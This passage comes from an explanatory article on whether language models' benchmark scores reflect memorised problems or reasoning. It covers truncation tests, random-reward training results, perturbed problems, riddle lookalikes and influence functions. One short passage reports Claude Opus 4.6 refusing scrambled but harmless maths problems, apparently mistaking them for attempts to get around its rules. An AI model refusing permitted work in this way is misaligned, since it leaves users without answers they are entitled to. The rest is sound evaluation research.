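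Wu and colleagues found such code in several of the recalled solutions. They take it as a sign that the training data contained benchmark problems with detailed solutions.

### Problems from before and after the cutoff

AIME has new problems every year, so one can compare a model's scores on problems released before and after its training. Qwen2.5 could have seen the 2024 problems in training but not those from 2025.

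The scores on complete problems conflict. With one greedy reply per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 5 of the 30 from 2025, which gives no hint of contamination. But its average score over 16 random replies fell from 18.3% on the 2024 problems to 6.9% on the 2025 ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score also fell, from 5.4% to 0.4%, so the newer problems may have been harder. With only 30 problems a year, one problem can change a score by more than three percentage points.

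The comparison is much clearer when the problems are truncated. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen reproduced the rest of six 2024 problems and no 2025 problems. It answered four 2024 problems correctly when it saw the full text, and also four when it saw only 40% of it. Random guessing on 30 problems would average about 0.03 correct answers. Qwen answered five 2025 problems correctly with the full text, one with 80% of it, and none with less.

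This method also depends on the cutoff date, but developers may add newer text in later stages of training. Even a problem published after the cutoff may closely resemble an older one.

### Random rewards and new arithmetic

Contamination became a central issue in 2025 because of an odd reinforcement learning result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each reply a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Training with random rewards seldom helped Llama or OLMo-2.

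Random rewards don't favour correct answers. Suppose 12 of a model's 16 replies are right. On average, six of those get a reward and six don't, so under GRPO the encouragement and discouragement cancel out.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was helping Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. To test this, they needed problems that Qwen couldn't have seen, so they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins these at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The resulting set, *RandomCalculation*, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

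45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which comes to about 8586.0004.

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward only for exact answers would seldom teach it anything. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, Wu and colleagues instead defined the correct reward as

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model writes 90, it gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

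Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards brought at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gradually disappeared on ten-step ones. When they reversed the rewards, so that wrong answers earned more, performance collapsed.

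They attribute the difference to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% up or down. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so under random rewards the increases and decreases roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, that limit never restricts the token, and its probability rises on average.

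Qwen already assigned high probabilities to the digits of its MATH-500 answers, which Wu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. Once the model had learned the required answer format, random rewards could strengthen the answers it recalled. On ten-step arithmetic, the dig​it probabilities varied more, and the model had no memorised answers for the rewards to strengthen.

The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others, although Wu and colleagues say it does. RandomCalculation is new, but it is also a different kind of test from MATH-500, with long decimals and no words to interpret. A model that improves on MATH-500 by choosing a better approach has little to choose on RandomCalculation, because the expression already fixes the operations.

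### Other explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues also think clipping strengthens what a model already tends to do, but they emphasise the habit of writing code rather than stored answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 replies, although nothing ran the code. Its replies were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of replies with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

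This shows that a change of style can produce much of the gain. Recall is still possible, because the code may itself be part of a memorised solution, as the 601 example suggests. Their results on AIME fit the contamination account better. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but on the 2025 problems all the rewards other than correct ones changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

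Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, after Wu and colleagues' criticism. In the new abstract, they keep the explanation based on clipping and code and don't mention contamination. They also warn that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Wu and colleagues point out that the chat template had lowered the starting score, which also makes the effect look larger than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several reinforcement-learning papers, and argue that such training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt does.

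In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both clipping and contamination as the cause. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off. Shao and colleagues had found that accuracy rose or fell by chance in runs without clipping. Chen, Li and colleagues also saw gains in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. However, they report that both the Llama base model and R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so these gains do not rule out contamination.

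They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If n of 16 replies are right, the right replies lose an average of n(16 − n)/16 units of credit compared with correct rewards. The loss is 4 units when 8 replies are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But this loss equals all the credit that correct rewards would have given those replies, so the formula may explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but not why the model improves.

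In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for incorrect answers and tracked *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. For MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo-2, both rose. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal activity from a trained Qwen model into the original. They could also raise or lower accuracy on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain neurons.

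However, they treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule also counts problems the model solved for some other reason. They chose Minerva Math as one of their two main examples of contamination because its scores changed so much, yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only one of its 272 problems when given the first 60% of each. Either the completion test missed a lot of contamination there, or random rewards can raise scores without contamination.

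Other evidence favours the second possibility. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated school arithmetic. Random rewards raised the accuracy of a version from the start of mid-training by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, so the effect is unreliable.

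Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model can't have been retrieving memorised problems during this training, because it saw none. The instruction apparently made it produce a useful way of answering, which training then strengthened by luck in some runs.

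The most plausible explanation is that random rewards can strengthen several things a model already does, including recalling an answer, writing in code and following a format. Contamination probably accounts for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but nobody has measured how much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

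### When a model has seen a problem but can't complete it

A completion test can easily miss contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the problems exactly. Qwen's developers trained that base model further to make Qwen3-8B, which completed only 5.8%. For the 14-billion-parameter pair, the figures were 43.6% and 7.4%. Further training can't change what a model has already seen, but it evidently made these models less able to continue a fragment word for word, or less likely to do so even when they could.

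Using the chat template also makes recall harder to detect. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of the problems correctly with the template and 53.6% without it.

Both effects make closed models harder to test, since their developers usually release only versions with further training, and users can't avoid the template. Outsiders may also be unable to see the probabilities of individual tokens, which Wu and colleagues used to examine Qwen's answers. Finding no sign of memorisation in a closed model is therefore even weaker evidence that a problem wasn't in the training data than finding none in an open base model.

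### Frontier models in 2026

Researchers can ask a model to guess a removed answer option through an ordinary chat interface, so they can try this test on closed models. Suppose a finance question has the options $410, $385, $467 and $502, and $410 is correct. The researcher removes $467 and shows the model the question and the first two options. Solving the problem gives $410, but it doesn't reveal which wrong number the author put third. If the options were 10, 20, 30 and 40, anyone could guess the third.

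Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used this test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). They kept only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or at most five words long, so that they could check for exact matches. All three models guessed the missing option far more often on three existing test sets, one on machine learning and two on finance, than on questions the researchers had newly generated.

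This suggests that the models had seen at least some of the older questions. The new questions show how often the models guess options by luck, but only if their options are about as hard to predict as those of the old questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new questions, which should, if anything, have made their options easier for Gemini to guess. Islam and colleagues think the models still guessed a few of the new options because of patterns in them.

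Their method of generating questions also shows that a clean test needs verified answers. A model read a textbook chapter, built a chain of solution steps and wrote a question to fit it, while a second model checked the result. This produced 1,854 questions for $515. Experts then solved a random sample, taking about 24 minutes per question, and found wrong answers in 3 of 100 machine-learning questions and none of 102 finance questions. Without such checks, an error in the answer key could be mistaken for a model's failure to reason.

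The textbooks may have been in the training data. A model can't recall a new question verbatim, but it may still solve it with a template learned from the same chapter.

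## Does the model still succeed when the problem is changed?

The strongest models nearly always still solve a school maths problem when only its names or numbers change. They fail much more often when a small change makes the familiar method wrong. Researchers measure this with a *perturbation test*, which compares a model's results on a problem and a deliberately changed version of it. The test can reveal that a model is relying on a memorised solution template, even if the exact problem was never in its training data. But scores can also fall because the new version is harder, ambiguous or difficult to read, so the kind of mistake a model makes is often more informative than the size of the drop.

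### What each kind of change can show

Suppose a patch of lily pads doubles in area every day and covers a lake on day 48. On what day did it cover half the lake? The patch doubled between day 47 and day 48, so it covered half on day 47. As in Hagendorff and Fabi's moss problem, the tempting mistake is to halve the time, which gives day 24 here.

If the patch instead starts from nothing and grows by an equal area each day, it covers t/48 of the lake after t days, so it covers half on day 24. A model that still answers 47 has probably subtracted one from the last day because the question looks like the famous puzzle.

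A model has to get both versions right, because a solver who always halves the time will get the second one right. GPT-3 seemed to halve the time in this way when Hagendorff and Fabi removed the doubling from their problems.

These are the answers that each route would give to several versions:

| Change | New version | Verbatim recall | Template: last day minus one | Reasoning from the stated conditions |
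|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles daily, full on day 48 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Wording | Algae double daily and cover a pond on day 48 | 47, if the model recognises the puzzle | 47 | 47 |
| Number | Doubles daily, full on day 30 | 47 | 29 | 29 |
| Irrelevant detail | Twelve ducks live on the lake | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Condition | Equal growth each day, full on day 48 | 47 | 47 | 24 |
| Number and condition | Equal growth each day, full on day 30 | 47 | 29 | 15 |

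Changing only the number in the problem detects verbatim recall, but not the use of a memorised template. Changing only the condition detects both but can't tell them apart, since both give 47. Changing the number and the condition together distinguishes recall, template use and reasoning. Adding the irrelevant detail about the ducks shouldn't affect any of the three, so a model that gets that version wrong may be using a cruder rule, such as including every number in the text in its calculation.

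The exact wording of the change matters too. If the question doesn't say that the patch starts from nothing, the patch may already cover part of the lake on day 0, and it would then cover half the lake before day 24. A scorer who expects 24 would mark a careful answer wrong.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into forms with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each form 50 times. They tested 25 models, with a prompt that contained eight worked examples and asked for steps. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant detail. These are some of the scores, in percent:

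| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some GSM8K problems had leaked into the training data, and they conclude more broadly that the models imitate solutions they have seen and can't reason logically. The first two columns only weakly support this broader conclusion, because GPT-4o lost just 0.1 points and o1-mini gained 1.5.

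The versions with more conditions are longer problems. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. The longest version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10. An hour then costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it. People would also make more mistakes on that version, so the lower scores are weak evidence of memorisation.

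Statisticians' objections concern the small drops in the second column. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 points, which gives a margin of roughly 6 points either way. Phi-3.5-mini's whole drop was 5.9 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact, and on that assumption the drop was significant for most models. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under that test, though they disagree with its assumptions. The test may also be too strict, because it treats the two sets of questions as unrelated when each new question is a copy of an old one.

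Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 sets of new questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Chance can produce a spread of that size. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score will have a standard deviation of about 4 points across sets, and Gemma2-9B's was 3.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 open models and found a significant drop in only half of them. Some models evidently do worse with new numbers, but this doesn't support a claim about language models in general.

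### Details that don't matter, or might

The irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) suggests that ambiguity caused much of this effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released these problems, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new details for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the full set, with drops close to those in the original study. GPT-5.5 then removed the questions whose added details it judged could affect the answer, leaving 117. One rejected detail said that three of a player's baskets were worth two points each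 rather than three, which could change the player's total. On the remaining questions, the three models' accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

One weakness of the filter is that GPT-5.5 is itself a language model and may have rejected exactly the details that confuse language models. However, a second, more lenient judge kept 36% of the questions, and the drop was still no larger than chance could produce. Ambiguity also doesn't account for every mistake in the original study. In the kiwi problem, the small kiwis should still have been counted. In another problem, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices because prices had been 10% lower the year before, although the question asked what the buyer should pay now.

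Irrelevant details still lower accuracy on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage, typically of about 37 words. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Scores fell for 37 of the models, by as much as 27.3 points, and reasoning models lost about as much accuracy as the others. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy but didn't reduce the drop caused by the passage.

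Akimitsu keeps the problems private, and they appear in no public source in their current form. The passage therefore can't have lowered accuracy by disrupting the models' recall of a published answer, although it may have led them to the wrong template. Because the problems are private, readers can't easily check that each passage really is irrelevant, which was the weak point of the kiwi study.

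In one of Akimitsu's side results, models that weren't asked for an explanation still gave one in 61.2% of replies to the clean problems and 55.3% of replies to those with an irrelevant passage. Irrelevant text can evidently affect whether a model shows its working.

### When the usual method stops working

In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard version, even though the hard version's text looks almost the same as the original. Every new problem has a different answer from its original. The researchers asked 18 models to show their steps and didn't let them run code.

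| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, is an example of a model recalling training problems. It solved 32.3% of the problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from its test set. After a simple change to the problems, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared. o1-mini showed no such pattern, solving 93.9% of the training problems before the simple change and 93.3% after it.

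The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret, because a model with no memory of the originals would also do worse on them. Huang and colleagues told the students to write changes that demand deeper understanding, such as raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for trial and error. The scores also come from old models, so they are mainly of historical interest.

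*ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) applied the same idea to programming contests. A typical change defeats a *greedy* method, which always takes the best-looking item next. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg, and the items weigh 6, 5 and 5 kg and are worth $12, $9 and $9. If you may cut items up, the greedy method works. It takes the 6 kg item, which is worth the most per kilogram, and fills the remaining space with part of another. If you must take whole items, the same method stops at $12 because neither 5 kg item fits in the remaining space, while the two lighter items together are worth $18. Before Song and colleagues accepted a new problem, they ran the original solution on it to confirm that it failed.

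GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the original problems and 55.8% of the altered ones on its first attempt when simply asked for a program. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. Asking both models to reason before writing the code raised their scores on the altered problems to 69.9% and 74.1%, respectively. These results cover only 52 problems, and the altered problems often require a faster program as well as a different method.

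Song and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's results by the year in which the original problem appeared:

| Year of the original | Original problems | Altered problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% | 38.2 points |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% | 23.1 points |

GPT-4o had its largest advantage on the oldest original problems, as expected if it had learned many of them in training. Its score on the altered problems hardly varied by year, which makes it less likely that the 2024 problems were simply harder. The 15-point fall in the difference between its original and altered scores is therefore reasonable evidence of memorisation. The remaining 23-point difference is not, because an original problem may be easier than its altered version even if the model has never seen it. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables give GPT-4o's overall score on altered problems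 as 50.0% in one place and 72.7% in another.

### Riddles without the trick

Difficulty is a much weaker explanation for failure when the changed problem is easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) edited famous puzzles until the answer was obvious. The best models of the time did well on the originals and poorly on the trivial versions. The paper also retold 64 of the trivial versions with a different setting and vocabulary but the same logic. A model that solves the retold version but fails the one that resembles the famous puzzle must be able to do the reasoning, so it failed because of the resemblance.

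Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 pairs of this kind. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the lookalike, he rides out on *Monday*, so the days of the week are enough to explain it.

Nine models answered each item ten times, and 100 people answered a few items each:

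| | Real riddles | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their mistakes on the lookalikes, the models used a trick where none was needed. Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle, a form of truncated-problem test. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve its lookalike. Harder or badly worded lookalikes wouldn't produce this pattern, so the pattern is the best evidence in the study that memory caused the mistakes.

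People mostly took the same questions literally, even though the ending "How is this possible?" can suggest a trick. Fascendini and colleagues accept that a model could reasonably expect one after reading thousands of riddles.

The study provides weaker evidence about models that reason before answering. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a reasoning mode. They had to switch it off for Qwen3.5 because its replies took too long. The models were therefore answering almost directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest gap, may have reasoned anyway, since Google Cloud says that programmers can't turn off its reasoning. Running the same 30 pairs with full reasoning would show whether written steps help a model answer correctly when the trick is gone.

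### Changing the story and the logic separately

*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) used puzzles in which people work out facts from what others know. In the classic one, children can see every forehead except their own, and their father announces that at least one is muddy. In each round, he asks whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. If you see only one muddy child, and that child knew the answer in the first round, they must have seen no mud on anyone else, so your forehead is clean.

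When everyone can see everyone else, a short formula is enough. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children first know in round

k − q + 1

and the clean ones know a round later. Gabay and colleagues kept this logic but invented new stories, such as gymnasts waiting to learn who has reached a final. They then changed the logic, so that each person saw only a random selection of the others. The formula no longer works, and a solver has to list the possible combinations and cross out those that the answers in each round rule out.

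The scores below give equal weight to questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no, and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Usual logic, classic story | Usual logic, new story | Changed logic, classic story | Changed logic, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

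When the puzzle kept its usual logic, changing the story hardly affected the models' success. These models were therefore not reciting the answer to a particular puzzle, though they may have recognised its structure and applied the formula.

The collapse in performance when the logic changes has two possible causes. Gabay and colleagues think that the models rely on a familiar pattern and have limited ability to work out what each person knows. The other possible cause is that the new puzzles take more work. Each has ten people and an announcement that at least eight share some feature, which leaves 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 combinations. The model has to check these against the answers from the first two rounds before it replies in the third. This is tedious, but reasoning models often write far longer solutions.

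Comparing the two stories under the changed logic avoids this problem, because both require the same amount of work. GPT-5 did much better on the new stories, as one would expect if the classic ones prompted it to use the usual formula. GPT-5-nano did better on the classic stories, which apparently helped it instead of misleading it.

Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 46%, did no better than guessing on the classic muddy-children puzzle with its usual logic. The prompt told models to write the answer first and explain it on the next line. A model without a separate reasoning stage would have had to answer before working through the puzzle, so these low scores may partly reflect the required answer format.

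### The same problem in scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 without changing the mathematics. They used 13 methods that a short program can reverse. Some spelled each word backwards or alternated the words of two problems, while others arranged the text in a grid to be read along a winding path. The prompt included the decoding rule when a model needed one.

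When the problems were disguised, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models lost up to 54% on average, and some scored zero on particular disguises. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training leads it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. The average counts refusals as wrong answers, but a refusal isn't evidence for or against mathematical ability.

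Tokenisation probably explains many of the other failures. A word with its letters scattered over a grid reaches the model as a string of unfamiliar tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the path through the grid ran along the rows, but 65% on the same problems when the path ran up and down the columns.

Long replies also cause failures. Decoding uses up tokens, and Golikov and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model reached the 32,000-token limit. In a separate test with ordinary text, they asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one reply and scored only the last. All the open models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone, perhaps because their working on the earlier problems interfered.

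This benchmark can't show whether a model has memorised AIME. Once a model has decoded a problem, it has the original text and can recall the answer if it has memorised it. GPT-5.4's good result therefore shows that it can decode the text and still solve the problem, whether by reasoning or recall. An open model's bad result may only show that it couldn't decode the text.

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which the familiar response to the disguised text does differ from the right one. Each prompt gave a list of words standing for digits and symbols, then a sum written in those words. One sum read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", which the list translated into 34825 + 6071, or 40896. OpenAI's o1 sometimes replied to the question about France, and DeepSeek-R1 made similar mistakes, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which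 are not reasoning models, consistently treated the task as addition. There were only five sums at each level of disguise, and all four models are old, but a wrong answer of "Paris" is much easier to interpret than a lower average score.

### Sorting the wrong answers

The most useful count is how often a model answers an altered problem with the answer to the original. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 altered lily-pad problems wrong. If 25 of the wrong answers are 47, the original answer, added difficulty is unlikely to explain the errors, because ordinary slips would produce many different numbers. Verbatim recall is an unlikely explanation if only one of them is 47. The count needs a baseline, because a model will sometimes reach the original answer by accident when it is a common one such as 0 or 1.

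For 15 of the 18 models Huang and colleagues tested, the original problem's answer made up less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions. They also compared the full replies and found that models almost never repeated their solutions to the original problems, so verbatim recall explains little of the drop.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to one another. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, three people are chosen *in order*, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must again be neighbours, but the second person chosen must also be the one in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is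 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 further attempts, so it could do the reasoning but didn't do so reliably. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors (eight solutions) and 25% of Claude's (five) to reusing the old problem's method or assumptions, though these percentages are rough because the samples are small.

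Counting only repeats of the original answer also misses cases where the model applies the old method to new numbers. In the version of the lily-pad problem where the patch grows by the same area each day and fills the lake on day 30, the old method of subtracting one day gives 29, which is wrong but differs from the original answer of 47. Researchers should therefore work out in advance what the old method would give on each altered problem and count that answer too.

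Reuse of a memorised solution is easier to spot in computer programs, because the method is visible in the code. Song and colleagues sorted 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs by hand. In 42.3% the model had reused the solution to the original problem, in 21.8% it had a suitable idea but the program was too slow, and only 9.0% were ordinary bugs. On a problem about packing a bag with whole items, the models' programs passed every test the researchers ran, even though they used the greedy method, which fails on other inputs. A model can therefore get a perfect score on an altered problem by reusing a memorised method, if the tests don't include a case where that method fails.

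## Is applying a learned method memory or reasoning?

Applying a learned method usually involves both memory and reasoning. A model that solves a new problem with a familiar method has remembered the method but still has to work out the answer. For example, the slope of the line through the points (2, 3) and (6, 11) is (11 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 2. A model may have seen the formula thousands of times but never this pair of points. Using new numbers therefore rules out only one of the four routes to a correct answer, verbatim recall.

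Besides altering problems, researchers have tried to trace methods back to the training text and to find signs of reasoning inside the network. Since May 2026, they have also had evidence from AI solutions to famous, previously unsolved problems.

### Tracing a reply to its training documents

An *influence function* estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less. The direct way to find out is to remove the document, train the model again and compare, but that would take a whole training run per document. The estimate uses calculus instead:

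influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of a particular reply, and L is the model's error on document x. The symbol ∇ shows how each quantity changes when the parameters change slightly. H describes how the error on the whole training set curves around θ, and so how strongly the other documents limit changes to the parameters. A score of 1 means the extra weight would raise the reply's log-probability by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as probable.

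*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's replies to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step sums, slopes and simple equations. The prompts included "Think step-by-step", so the reasoning was explicitly prompted.

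A document that influenced the reply to one slope question usually had a similar influence on other slope questions, whatever the numbers. Factual questions mostly drew on different documents from one another. The documents at the top of the rankings differed too:

| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
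| Slope questions with the procedure in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For the slope questions, the influential documents included a short JavaScript function that calculates a line's equation from two points. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents about ten times as often as expected by chance.

For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, Ruis and colleagues did find the result of an intermediate step in the sample, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. The models could have drawn heavily on those documents but apparently didn't.

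Each document usually had less influence on replies to reasoning questions than on replies to factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the reply. But in the larger model, the most influential documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues had expected the opposite, with factual recall depending more heavily on a few documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times in training to memorise it, though they also think the difference could be noise.

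The main weakness is that the sample is a small part of the pretraining text, so the models may have relied on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for sums as easy as (7 − 4) × 7, and the highly ranked documents were clearly relevant. When they repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, the shared influence mostly disappeared, though some of the remaining influence came from the layout of the steps.

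The estimate also leaves out all the instruction-tuning data and the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. It can't show where the models learned to write out steps. It also can't distinguish a template from a general method, because a page that explains the slope formula would help a model learn either one.

A chain of thought can also help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning helps models answer factual questions that they almost never get right without it. The extra computation helps, and so does writing down related facts, which makes the right one easier to retrieve. Most of the gain does not come from breaking the question into parts. When the model invents some of the related facts, its final answer is more often wrong.

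### Looking for a switch inside the network

If recall and reasoning use different parts of a network, an observer might be able to tell which one a model is using. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes what would be good evidence of such a separation. Disrupting the parts used for recall should damage a model's memory for facts but not its reasoning, and disrupting the parts used for reasoning should do the reverse.

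Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, propose something simpler than separate parts. Each layer of a transformer represents a token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They recorded this point at the end of each question, just before the model began its answer. Then they subtracted the average for factual questions from the average for reasoning questions:

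r = average(reasoning questions) − average(factual questions)

The result is a direction in that space. In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, reasoning questions mostly lay towards one end of it and factual questions towards the other. Programming problems, which need both reasoning and factual knowledge, fell near the middle. For Llama3-8B, a question's position along the direction correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question required.

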